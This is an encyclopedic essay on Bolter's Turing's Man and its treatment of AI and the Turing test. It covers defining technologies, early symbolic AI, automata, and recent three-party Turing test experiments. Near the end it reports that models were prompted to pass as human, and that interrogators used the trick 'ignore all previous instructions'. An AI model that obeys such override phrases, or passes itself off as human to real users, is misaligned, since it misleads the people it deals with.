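# J. David Bolter on Artificial Intelligence and the Turing Test in Turing's Man (1984)

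## The book, its author and the artificial intelligence of its time

*Turing's Man: Western Culture in the Computer Age* is a 1984 book by J. David Bolter, a classicist who also trained in computer science. The title refers to Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer before anyone had built one. The book is about how computers change people's ideas about themselves. Bolter saw artificial intelligence (AI) as the most ambitious form of that influence. He doubted that AI researchers would soon build the minds they promised, but he thought they were changing the common picture of the human mind whether or not they succeeded. In summer 1984 he also published *Artificial Intelligence*, an eighteen-page essay in the journal *Daedalus* that covers some of the same ground.

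Bolter's curriculum vitae, Georgia Tech's *Jay David Bolter*, lists a first degree in Greek from Toronto, then a doctorate in classics (1977) and a master's in computer science (1978), both from the University of North Carolina. He taught classics there from the late 1970s until 1991. David Packard, son of the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, had built a minicomputer system in the department for editing and searching classical texts. Bolter worked as his assistant and kept the machine running after Packard left. *Machine Enhanced (Re)minding* (Barnet, 2012), a history of Bolter's later writing software that draws on interviews with him, quotes him tracing the book to that job.

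Bolter spent 1982–83 as a visiting fellow in computer science at Yale. Barnet places him in the Yale AI Project, the group under Roger Schank, and Bernstein, in *Storyspace 3*, also places him in Schank's laboratory. Schank wanted to know how a mind finds the past episode most relevant to the present, and people around him wrote programs that understood or made up simple stories. Bolter's Daedalus essay probably reflects Schank's influence, though it does not name him. The typical AI program in the essay reads a story or a news report, stores the facts and answers questions about them, and the worked example of computerized knowledge is a trip to the shops. Bolter told Barnet that AI researchers of the time all worked with linked "nets of ideas", which they regarded as thinking and he was inclined to regard as a kind of writing.

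The book has twelve chapters, whose contents the bookseller Schweitzer lists in full. The first two are an introduction and a history of technology. The next eight explain how the computer works and then how it handles mathematics, logic, space, time, language, memory and creation. Chapter 11 covers AI, and chapter 12 is the conclusion. Chapter 11 opens with a part called "Turing's game", after the imitation game, Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. The titles of its other four parts refer to language and memory, the making of artificial humans, the electronic picture of humanity, and the relation between a maker and his product.

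### Defining technologies

The idea of a "defining technology" connects these chapters. In his New York Times review, Christopher Lehmann-Haupt (1984) quotes Bolter's definition of it as a technology that "develops links, metaphorical or otherwise, with a culture's science, philosophy, or literature", and so is always available as a metaphor or model. By this standard, even an indispensable machine qualifies only if thinkers use it to explain other things.

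Bolter picks the spindle and the potter's wheel for the ancient Greeks. Knox (2004), summarizing the opening chapters, notes that Plato closes the *Republic* with a vision of the afterlife that features a spindle, and that Aristotle often argued from the work of skilled craftsmen. The weight-driven clock took their place in modern Europe. It divided time into uniform mathematical units, and Bolter links the resulting habit of measuring and abstracting to the astronomy of Copernicus and Kepler. The steam engine later led people to see the human body as a heat engine and to want to dominate nature. The computer then recast nature as data and the mind as a processor of information. Bolter calls people who accept that description "Turing's men".

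In Lehmann-Haupt's account, Bolter traces the computer to the clock and the steam engine but thinks it also brings its users closer to the ancient Greeks, because a programmer, like a potter, has a skill and judges it by the product.

Plato's text does contain the spindle, but a collection of such metaphors can't establish that spinning shaped what he was able to think, since a writer may use a familiar object simply to make an idea vivid. Knox thought the argument close to technological determinism, the view that tools drive culture, although he found the treatment of the computer unusually specific. Bolter's milder claim in the Daedalus essay, that contemporary technology has always conditioned people's view of their own nature "in part", is easier to defend.

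### The Turing machine

Turing described his machine in a 1936 paper on logic, as a thought experiment, more than a decade before there were programmable electronic computers. Bolter explains it as a self-contained game, and the philosopher A. J. Ayer relays the explanation in his March 1984 review for The New York Review of Books. The board is a tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank. A marker points at one cell, and the machine is in one of two states. At every turn, a rule determines which symbol to write in the cell, whether the marker moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. The game continues until a rule ends it, and the answer is whatever is then on the tape.

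A Turing machine with only two states, A and B, can find out whether a row of 1s on its tape is odd or even in number without counting them. It starts at the left-hand end in state A. Whenever the marker is on a 1, the machine leaves the 1 alone, moves right and switches to the other state. When the marker reaches a blank, the machine writes 0 for even if it is in state A or 1 for odd if it is in state B, then stops.

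Bolter's grander example is calculating the thrust needed to put a spacecraft into orbit. This takes far more rules and tape, but every step is of the same kind. One universal machine can do the work of all the others, which is why a single computer can run any program. As Ayer's review points out, Turing's main purpose in 1936 was to find the limits of such procedures, and he showed that some questions in logic cannot be settled by any mechanical method. Fourteen years later, he proposed that a machine of this sort might rival human intelligence.

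### From model neurons to symbols

The Daedalus essay opens with a definition of AI by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. Minsky wrote in 1968 that AI is the science of getting machines to do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". The definition doesn't specify how machines should do them, and researchers had already tried more than one way.

An early idea was to copy the brain. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts worked out the mathematics of a net of simplified nerve cells, and Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann also compared the brain's hardware with the computer's. If a neuron was a simple electrical switch, a computer might be able to reproduce the whole network. Engineers built small learning networks in the 1950s, but Marshall (1992), in the magazine *Mediamatic*, writes that neither the technology nor the theory was advanced enough,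 while general-purpose computers seemed to offer more scope. Bolter also points to physiology, since the brain, with its dense branching connections and complicated chemistry, looked less and less like a circuit of logical components. He reports that from the mid-1950s most AI specialists gave up modelling the brain and tried to model the mind, including memory, inference and the use of language.

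Bolter treated the case against network models as settled, but Barnet notes that work by John Hopfield and David Rumelhart revived them in the early 1980s, while he was writing. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks descended from those earlier models. The AI Bolter describes is symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to labelled symbols, and some of his objections are specific to that method.

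Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, an early landmark of symbolic AI, in December 1955 and wrote it with J. C. Shaw. The National Academies Press memoir *Allen Newell* describes it as the program usually regarded as the birth of AI. It proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A blind search through possible proofs would have been hopeless, so the program used heuristics, or rules of thumb. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* describes one that compares the present state with the goal and chooses a step that reduces the difference.

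The makers of the Logic Theorist saw it as a contribution to psychology as well as engineering. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held that a psychological theory should predict a problem solver's performance and explain which processes produce it, and that a program could do this for human beings. They even named the Logic Theorist as co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it.

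### The forecasts for 1968

In November 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints long extracts. Simon said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", but admitted that the examples were "still very few". He could point to the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell two letters apart, a computer that designed small electric motors, a fair checkers player, and a machine in Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina.

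On that basis he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. McCarty (2002), in *16.023 read it tonight*, gives the deadline as 1 January 1968.

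The mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to apply words like "think" and "create" to machines without defining them. Simon and Newell answered that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

The chess forecast was not met until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. It was not an official title match, but Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, Simon reckoned that he had been off by a factor of four. For the theorem, Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, proposed a 1996 result in which software at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof that settled an algebra problem Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. Both results came nearly thirty years after the deadline. Sullivan could think of no match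 for the music forecast and asked other readers for one. This partly reflects the forecast itself, since "accepted by critics" is not a very precise test.

The psychology forecast matters most for Bolter, and its history is the oddest. Gigerenzer and Goldstein show that psychologists ignored the new theory for years. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the computer view of the mind, had its own computer but by 1969 had still run no simulations of thought on it. In 1965–66 the computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists accepted the theory in the late 1970s, when small computers reached their own laboratories. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that researchers adopted the computer as a theory of mind once they were using it every day as a tool.

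This is about the closest anyone has come to independent support for the idea of a defining technology, and it is better evidence than Plato's spindle because it includes dates and a mechanism. Simon found the account of the slow uptake convincing but thought the argument one-sided. He wrote to the two authors that only people already trying to describe human beings as information processors could have seen that the computer might be used for this. If he was right, the machine spread the metaphor but was not its only source.

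Bolter wrote in 1984 that Simon and other enthusiasts had "fanned the flames with extravagant claims", and decades later many of their forecasts were still unfulfilled. Simon had not changed his position. In an interview with Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, he said he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do.

### The state of the field in 1984

Bolter estimated that programs of the time played checkers and backgammon about as well as any human and could beat any amateur at chess, but still lost to grandmasters. He explains why with a passage from David Levy, which Ayer's review reproduces. Levy says that there are more than 10<sup>120</sup> possible games of chess, so a computer that tried to work through all of them would need millions of years for a single move. The arithmetic is sound, but it rules out only perfect play. To beat Kasparov in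 1997, Deep Blue only had to calculate further ahead than he did.

Many AI researchers had come to find chess too mechanical and wanted to work on something indisputably human, above all language. They wrote programs that read stories and answered questions about them. Others worked on vision and tried to get a computer to pick out geometrical figures in a television picture. Hopes for commercial use rested on expert systems, which drew conclusions from hundreds or thousands of rules of thumb taken from specialists. These systems diagnosed patients, judged whether a rock formation was likely to hold oil, and identified organic compounds.

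Barnet dates a second AI boom to 1980–1987, when corporations around the world adopted expert systems and the Japanese government paid for an ambitious "fifth generation" computer project. The US Department of Defense gave AI what Bolter calls "handsome support". The backers expected robots for jobs beyond the assembly line, more accurate bombs, and programs that would take orders directly from executives and officers.

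Bolter thought most of this was years, perhaps decades, away. He wrote that many laymen believed computers could already understand speech, read a newspaper or steer a car by television camera, though no existing program could "do more than parody these achievements". He expected industrial robots and narrow expert systems to matter soon, but thought it would be a long time before anyone could feed a home computer a copy of the *New York Times* and get back a reliable summary. That took roughly four decades, until the language models of the 2020s, so he judged the length of the wait far better than Simon had. He called the practical applications "the less interesting half of the story". The other half was the idea behind the programs, that human beings are nature's own digital computers.

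## Artificial intelligence as the typical ambition of the computer age

Bolter thought that AI used a new machine to pursue an old ambition. The physicist John Ziman, reviewing the book's British edition for the London Review of Books, reports that Bolter saw AI as another attempt at "making a human being by other than the ordinary reproductive means". People who attempt this are trying to rise above the place that nature gave them.

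### A history of artificial humans

On this account, people in each age try to make an artificial human with the technology that impresses them most. The Greeks had the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor whose statue came to life. Ziman connects the myth with a Greek belief that the essence of a thing lay in its outward form. Europeans influenced by Descartes, who thought of animals as mechanisms, wanted a clockwork figure. AI researchers try to build only the mind.

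In the first chapter of *Turing's Man* (e-book edition, 2014), Bolter observes that writers who describe the creation of the world generally assume a creator, whom they picture as a craftsman or technologist. Someone who builds an artificial human takes over that role.

Bolter recounts the mechanical part of the history in the Daedalus essay. Clockmakers put moving human and animal figures on their clocks as early as the thirteenth century. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, falling water drove figures of Neptune, Orpheus, nymphs and shepherds in the gardens of Europe. The most famous automata of the eighteenth century included Vaucanson's duck, which quacked, ate and excreted. Jaquet-Droz made a boy who wrote a message with pen and ink, and a girl whose fingers played a tune on a harpsichord. Later the Spanish engineer Torres Quevedo built an electromechanical chess player, and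 in the 1950s the physiologist Grey Walter designed an electromechanical "turtle" that could find its way around obstacles on the floor.

Descartes and Leibniz both compared living bodies to clockwork, and Bolter says the automata illustrated mechanically what the two philosophers had argued. He is right to say "illustrated", because Vaucanson and Jaquet-Droz built their machines after both men had died. The automata can't have suggested the clockwork view of life, though they may have made it more popular.

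The pattern is also less consistent than the summary suggests. Bolter has found an ambition that recurs, but not a rule that every age follows. He counts the steam engine as a defining technology, but the essay's list includes no steam-powered human. His defining technologies for Greece are the spindle and the potter's wheel, but Pygmalion used neither to make his statue. *Digital People* (2004), a history of artificial beings, cautions that not all inventors were trying to copy people, since some wanted only to emulate certain aspects of human behaviour.

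### The programmers' reply

AI researchers disliked being compared to toymakers, and Bolter presents their reply fairly. They would say the old automata were trivial because they copied only external features and rigid actions. The writing boy looked human, but he could write only one message or a few, and his makers had to express each one in a complicated arrangement of gears. In their view, gears were the wrong technology for imitating what is fundamental in human nature, such as solving problems and using language. Electromechanical devices were a step toward imitating these abilities, but the researchers held that only the computer could succeed.

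Bolter concedes "some justice to this claim", because a computer is more flexible than a clock or a switchboard. But he keeps the comparison because each technology has had its own power as a metaphor, and the clockwork toys expressed the excitement of precise mechanics just as AI programs express the excitement of electronics. He calls AI specialists toymakers with "expensive, powerful, and prestigious toys", and adds that they were especially anxious about their status because even other computer specialists questioned their work.

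Bolter should have conceded more. A mechanical boy that can write three sentences differs in kind from a program that can answer a question nobody has asked before, and the language models of the 2020s have made this obvious. His remaining point still holds because it concerns what people read into their machines, and an eighteenth-century audience could draw conclusions about human nature from a very limited automaton.

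### How a small field could represent an age

AI was not typical of computing in the ordinary sense of being what most technicians worked on. Bolter writes in the essay that twenty years earlier Minsky and his colleagues had been "misfits in the world of computing", where most people applied computers to engineering and business. In the book he says that the large majority of computers still did mundane work such as controlling inventories and preparing invoices.

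AI can be typical in another sense, as the extreme form of an experience that all programmers share. In Bolter's account, engineers have been making machines more self-sufficient and moving the people who control them farther away since the steam engine, if not before, and the computer is the latest stage. Once a programmer starts a program, the machine may run for minutes or hours without attention. One program can bring the space shuttle down from orbit with no help from the pilot, and another can type a letter in perfect paragraphs. Programs can even surprise the people who wrote them, often through some disastrous error. Bolter thinks this independence makes it "almost irresistible" for millions of programmers to compare the computer with a person, and AI researchers took the comparison seriously enough to build a science on it.

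Bolter chooses his defining technologies in the same way. Carpentry and masonry were about as important to the ancient world as spinning and pottery, but poets and philosophers found spinning and pottery more suggestive. Crop rotation and the moldboard plough changed medieval Europe more than early clocks did, but, as he puts it, "not many philosophers and theologians compared the world to a lentil bean".

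This is a reasonable way to choose, but it depends on the historian's judgement of what people found suggestive. A historian who thought the data bank was the most telling product of the age, because of its effect on privacy, could use the same method to write a different book.

### People who take on the qualities of computers

Bolter cared less about whether machines would ever think than about whether people would "take on the qualities of digital computers". In his next sentence, quoted on a page about the book by the art exhibition documenta, he calls this "the fundamental promise and threat of the computer age".

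Knox quotes a passage from the introduction in which man, by making a machine think as he does, "recreates himself, defines himself as a machine". Suppose a programmer wants a computer to diagnose patients. The programmer has to describe diagnosis as rules applied to data, and may then begin to see a doctor as someone who applies rules to data. People can come to accept this description even if the program works poorly. Bolter therefore did not think it mattered, for his purposes, whether Turing was right about what machines could do by 2000.

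The sociologist Sherry Turkle held a similar view. *Misidentification's Promise*, an essay on the Turing test in literature, quotes a passage in which she writes that the computer's "evocative nature" does not depend on AI researchers eventually duplicating people.

### Turing's man and Faustian man

Bolter contrasts Turing's man, his new type of person, with the older Faustian man, named after the scholar of German legend who sold his soul for knowledge and power. Faustian man is the modern European who looks for deep causes and recognizes no limit to what he may know or control. In the passages Lehmann-Haupt quotes, both types analyze problems, but Faustian man did so to "get to the bottom" of them, while Turing's man "analyzes not primarily to understand but to act". Turing's man treats knowledge as a skill, which he has if he can give the right answer when asked, because a deeper understanding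 would not make the program work any better.

According to the publisher's description of the book, the programmer and the classical philosopher both distrust infinity, accept limits on human achievement, and believe that results matter more than motives. In a passage that Ziman reproduces, Bolter writes as one of "the last generation of the Western European mentality", whose ideals were fading, rather than as one of the new people.

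Most surprisingly, Bolter thought computers were unlikely to bring about the surveillance state of Orwell's novel, which many people expected when *Turing's Man* came out in 1984. Turing's man talks about "options" rather than "destiny" and does not take himself or his world in deadly earnest. An age of such people may not produce a Michelangelo or a Goethe, but it is also less likely to produce a Hitler or a Napoleon, because totalitarian leaders depended on an intensity of will that such an age lacks. Bolter thought Turing's man might lean more towards anarchy. Lehmann-Haupt suspected that this was "whistling past the graveyard", though he also found a "homely sense" in it.

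The suspicion was justified, because Bolter's argument is about the character of tyrants, not the power of institutions. In *Technopoly*, the critic Neil Postman (1992) describes a danger it leaves out. He writes that computers had strengthened armies, banks and tax agencies, while ordinary people had become easier to track and control. Computers also gave officials something to blame. Postman's worst example is Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, who might never have had to answer for his actions if he could have said that a battery of computers had sent the Jews to the crematoria. A clerk who thinks in terms of options and results would do well in such a system without a Faustian will. Bolter did qualify his claim, saying that computers may be incompatible with the totalitarian monster "at least in its classic form".

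### Was Bolter for or against?

The two philosophically minded reviewers, Ayer and Ziman, read Bolter's view of AI in nearly opposite ways. In The New York Review of Books, Ayer asked whether people should accept a machine as a person if its behaviour met every test they use to judge that other humans are conscious. He thought, with some hesitation, that they should, and he believed that Bolter had no such hesitation. He said that Bolter sometimes treats the assimilation of human beings to Turing machines as "an accomplished fact". Ziman found Bolter "somewhat scornful" of AI and convinced that its official goal was out of reach in practice.

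Ayer had some reason for his reading. He quotes Bolter's prediction that the spread of Turing's men would bring "the most complete integration of humanity and technology" in the history of Western cultures. But Bolter was predicting people's habits and beliefs, which doesn't commit him to conscious machines. In the Daedalus essay, Bolter dismisses the debate over whether computers can really think as "sterile", a word Ayer also uses for it.

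Ziman is closer to Bolter's view of machines. Bolter says in the essay that AI specialists have "gone too far", and he compares them unflatteringly with toymakers. But "scornful" misses his interest in their work. He calls many of their programs "triumphs of craftsmanship" and is fascinated by both what the comparison between mind and computer gets right and what it distorts. He asks his readers for "neither a complete rejection nor blind acceptance" of it. Bolter doubted that machines were becoming people but believed that people were coming to see themselves as machines, and each reviewer noticed mainly one of these beliefs.

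### Does technology drive the change?

Ayer also pointed out that many people were not Turing's men, and said he was too old to become one himself. The objection matters because Bolter's argument can look like technological determinism, as it did to Knox. In a guide to the debate, Chandler (1995) says technological determinism is still the most popular and influential theory of how technology relates to society, but notes that scholars have increasingly criticized it and that rigorous proof is scarce on any side.

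In his first chapter, Bolter writes that technology "does not call forth major cultural changes by itself". He compares a defining technology to a magnifying glass that gathers scattered ideas into one bright ray. Mathematical logic, structural linguistics and behavioural psychology all existed without the computer, and each was a minor upheaval on its own. The computer gave them a common example that a large audience could grasp. Particular thinkers are also necessary to make a technology a defining one. Descartes and his followers helped to do this for the clock, and some early poet did it for spinning with the myth of the Fates, who spin the thread of each life.

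Bolter doesn't always keep to this moderate position. A few pages earlier he states flatly that a scientist or philosopher who works at a computer "will think in different ways" from one who works with paper or parchment.

Bolter would presumably reply to Ayer's point with a sentence that Ayer himself quotes, which says that anyone may become one of Turing's men by working with a computer in an "intimate and prolonged" way and picking up its terms in thought and speech. As Bolter expected, a large part of the world's educated population now works with computers in this way. Whether they have also picked up the computer's terms is less certain. In 1984, close work with a computer often meant programming it, so users had to break problems into explicit steps and felt the machine's limits every day. Someone who edits documents or talks to a chatbot in ordinary English gets much less of that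 training. Computers may have spread so widely partly because their users no longer had to think like Turing's men.

### Synthetic intelligence

Bolter's alternative to artificial intelligence was "synthetic intelligence", in which people direct the computer as a tool instead of building a replacement for the human intellect. Ziman considered this the feasible project. The computer would supply encyclopedic knowledge, instant recall, reliable logic and tireless work, and the person would decide how to use them. He thought children who had grown up with computers already used them as extensions of their brains, just as they used bicycles as extensions of their muscles.

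*Alles veilig*, a Dutch discussion of the book, explains why Bolter found the idea hopeful. People who use computers as tools think in steps and are always aware of what the machine can't do. That experience could become a metaphor for a wider view of the world that has no place for infinity or boundless growth. In this view, every solution is one of several, and people keep replacing old solutions with new ones.

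Ziman also concluded, contrary to Bolter's main fear, that if computers take over the parts of science that resemble calculation, scientists have less need to think like computers and may be freer to use their imagination. This is plausible, but it assumes that people will hand over only the mechanical work. Bolter's history of machinery gives a reason to doubt that, since he describes engineers steadily moving the human controller farther from the process. Synthetic intelligence requires engineers to stop at a certain point, and nothing in that history suggests they will.

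### Postman's debt to Bolter

Postman took up the idea eight years later and credited Bolter. In *Technopoly*, an attack on the authority Americans grant to technology, he writes that the title *Turing's Man* suggests the most comprehensive idea the computer conveys. He then says that the computer redefines humans as "information processors" and nature as information to be processed, which is very close to Bolter's wording. He lists Bolter's book in his bibliography. A few pages later, Postman repeats almost word for word Bolter's remark that computers direct work rather than do it, but there he names only the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose phrase "command and control" both men use.

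Postman was much more hostile to the metaphor than Bolter was, calling it "metaphor gone mad." In his account, people first say that humans resemble machines in some respects, then that humans are little else but machines, then that humans are machines, and finally that machines are human. Bolter wanted to find out where the comparison was apt and where it failed, so he would have stopped at the first step.

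### The "messianic quality" of AI

Bolter ended the Daedalus essay by predicting that AI would become more important as a way of looking at the mind, "regardless of the success of the programs themselves". Eventually the culture would absorb the metaphor, as it would absorb the computer, and AI would lose its "messianic quality". There would be programs for language, expert advice and robotics, some better than others. One day a new technology would supply new metaphors, and essays on AI, including his own, would seem as quaint as *L'Homme-machine*, the eighteenth-century philosopher La Mettrie's scandalous account of human minds and bodies as clockwork.

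The metaphor spread. In 1992 Postman reported that people commonly talked of "programming" themselves and described their brains as "hard wiring" that could retrieve data. People also described computers in biological terms. In November 1988 a self-copying program clogged about six thousand computers on and beyond the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Raymond Gozzi studied the press coverage and found that newspapers wrote about "infected" machines, attempts at quarantine and hopes for a vaccine.

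Vocabulary is weak evidence of how people see computers and themselves, though Postman took such language as evidence of a profound shift in those views. People talk about letting off steam without thinking of themselves as machines. Likewise, a study of people who adopt words common in chatbot output could show that they copy phrases they often meet, but not that they reason differently or have come to regard themselves as machines.

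The other half of Bolter's forecast, that the grand hopes for AI would fade among programs that were useful and uneven, has held up poorly so far. In the essay he recalls that AI specialists of the 1960s spoke of creating a new species for the planet. In 2026 the leading AI companies openly aim at superintelligence, meaning machines that outdo humans at nearly every mental task. The fears are on the same scale. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* cites a twelve-minute video, "AI could wipe out the working class", which US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Bolter set no date, so he may yet be right, but he did not allow for what would happen to the grand hopes if the programs became very good.

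## Turing's test: could a machine pass it, and what would passing show?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of how well a machine could play the imitation game. He thought the original question was too vague to argue about, and that defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage would turn the matter into an opinion poll, which he called absurd. AI researchers still quoted the game's terms with approval in 1984.

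### The game of 1950

The game is first played without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They answer by teleprinter so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. If asked about his hair, the man might reply that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman can protest that she is the real woman, but the man can type the same thing.

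Turing then lets a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The test therefore compares two error rates and has no fixed pass mark. Later in the article he restates the game with a computer in the man's place and a man in the woman's. He doesn't say whether the computer should still pretend to be a woman, though he assumes that its best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. Most later versions have the machine pretend to be human.

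The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764. The player answers 105621, which is 100 too low, the kind of mistake a person might make.

Turing admitted that the game put machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would do badly too, because his slow arithmetic would expose him. A machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it lost, so its failure would prove little. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but said nobody need worry about it if a machine could play well.

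Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, points out that these figures belong to the forecast and not to the criterion. The predicted machine would fool interrogators in three games out of ten, well short of the five expected if they could not tell it from a person and had to guess.

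### One partner or two

The game Bolter describes in the Daedalus essay is simpler than Turing's. Someone sits at a terminal connected to a second room and has five minutes to find out, by typing questions, whether the room contains a person or a computer. This version leaves out the man and the woman, and the computer no longer competes against a human rival.

This makes the game easier for the machine. Turing's interrogator can compare two sets of answers and knows that exactly one of them comes from the machine. Bolter's interrogator can only compare the answers with a general idea of how people write, and a trusting interrogator could call every partner human. Jones and Bergen (2026) add in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that doing well alone shows that a machine is easy to mistake for a person, while winning half its games against real people shows that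 it is indistinguishable from them.

Experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used the one-partner design, and people judged OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. In trials of the three-player game with older language models, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

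### Two doubts about the deadline

Bolter wrote that no existing program "could participate meaningfully" even in this easier game, and that the prediction, with sixteen years left, would "probably fail". With the same caution, he doubted that home computers would soon summarize a newspaper reliably.

In The New York Review of Books, Ayer also expected the forecast to fail, but for engineering reasons. To pass, a machine would need encyclopedic knowledge and "a stock of cunning", and he didn't think engineers could supply both in the time Turing allowed, though he saw no logical obstacle. He also thought no sensible person would pay to build such an all-purpose machine when specialized computers could direct traffic or replace filing clerks.

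Ayer was right about how large the task was. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the programs that eventually passed, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at eight binary digits each, they fill more than three thousand times the storage that Turing thought sufficient. But Ayer misjudged the incentive. Companies have spent vast sums on all-purpose language programs, partly because a program that can discuss anything can also do a lot of specialized work.

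### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the three-player game with modern language models. They first reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a longer experiment in the 2026 journal article. The 284 participants in the first experiments were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human.

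Some models received only a basic prompt, which explained the game and told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. If interrogators couldn't pick out ELIZA either, a good score for the language models would mean only that people were guessing.

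The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
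| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 73% of its games, meaning that interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Without the persona it won 36%, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

These results also show that Turing's forecast set a low threshold. A machine meets it by winning 30% of its games, which GPT-4.5 did overall even with the basic prompt. ELIZA missed it by less than three percentage points among the Prolific participants. ELIZA might not have done as well in 1984, when Bolter said no program could take part meaningfully. Many of the people who picked it as the human thought it was too rude or sarcastic for an AI, presumably because modern chatbots had led them to expect politeness.

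*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticized the design of several earlier experiments of this kind, including one that Jones and Bergen published in 2024. One of its objections was that the conversations were too short. The fifteen-minute experiment is a reasonable answer to that. It had 205 participants and nearly three times as many messages per game, and both language models still passed. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that they haven't tried expert interrogators, cash rewards or conversations of an hour or more. People who knew a lot about language models did no better than anyone else, but that is weaker evidence than a trial with specialists would be.

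Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues reported a much broader comparison in October 2026, in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, such as captioning images, associating words and estimating colours, and ran 72,191 tests with human and AI judges. As the title indicates, the gap was narrowing but still there, so passing for human in a chat doesn't make a system humanlike in everything.

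Bolter was right that no machine would pass Turing's test by 2000. Good evidence of a machine passing the three-player game came in 2025, seventy-five years after Turing's article instead of fifty. Simon's chess forecast was further off, since chess took four times as long as he predicted. But a missed deadline is weak evidence about what machines could eventually do, and Bolter gives no argument in his essay that they would never pass.

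### What the interrogators were judging

Turing expected the interrogator to ask about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In the five-minute experiments, Jones and Bergen found questions about knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk, such as questions about the witness's job or day. A witness's ignorance was one of the better signs that it was a real person. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions.

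Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits people's idea of a human being, rather than intelligence directly. The best evidence for this is the persona prompt, which doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any more intelligent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human but were worse at figuring out what that would take.

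*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) replies to six common criticisms of the test, including the charges that people are too easily fooled and that passing teaches nothing about AI. Gonçalves traces all six largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, whom Bolter lists among the opponents of AI. The experiments support Weizenbaum's side to some extent, since ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its five-minute games. But slang alone can't explain a 73% success rate against real people who were also trying to seem human. Staying in character while answering any question takes an ability with language that ELIZA never had.

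### The Chinese room

Bolter retells the American philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument, now known as the Chinese room, that even a perfect performance would not show understanding. Suppose someone has written a flawless program that takes in a story in Chinese and answers questions about it sensibly in idiomatic Chinese. This would be a perfected version of the story-reading programs that Schank's group was writing at Yale. An AI specialist would say that the program understands Chinese, because to him knowing the language means being able to turn Chinese questions into good Chinese answers.

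Searle now replaces the computer with a man who speaks English but knows no Chinese. The man has the program's rules written out in English. He looks at the patterns of lines on the paper, finds the rule that applies and copies out the new patterns it calls for. He is slow, but his answers match the computer's because he follows the same rules. He has done everything the program requires and has no idea what the story is about, so Searle concludes that carrying out a program isn't enough for understanding.

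One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules. The whole system would then be inside his head, and he still wouldn't know Chinese.

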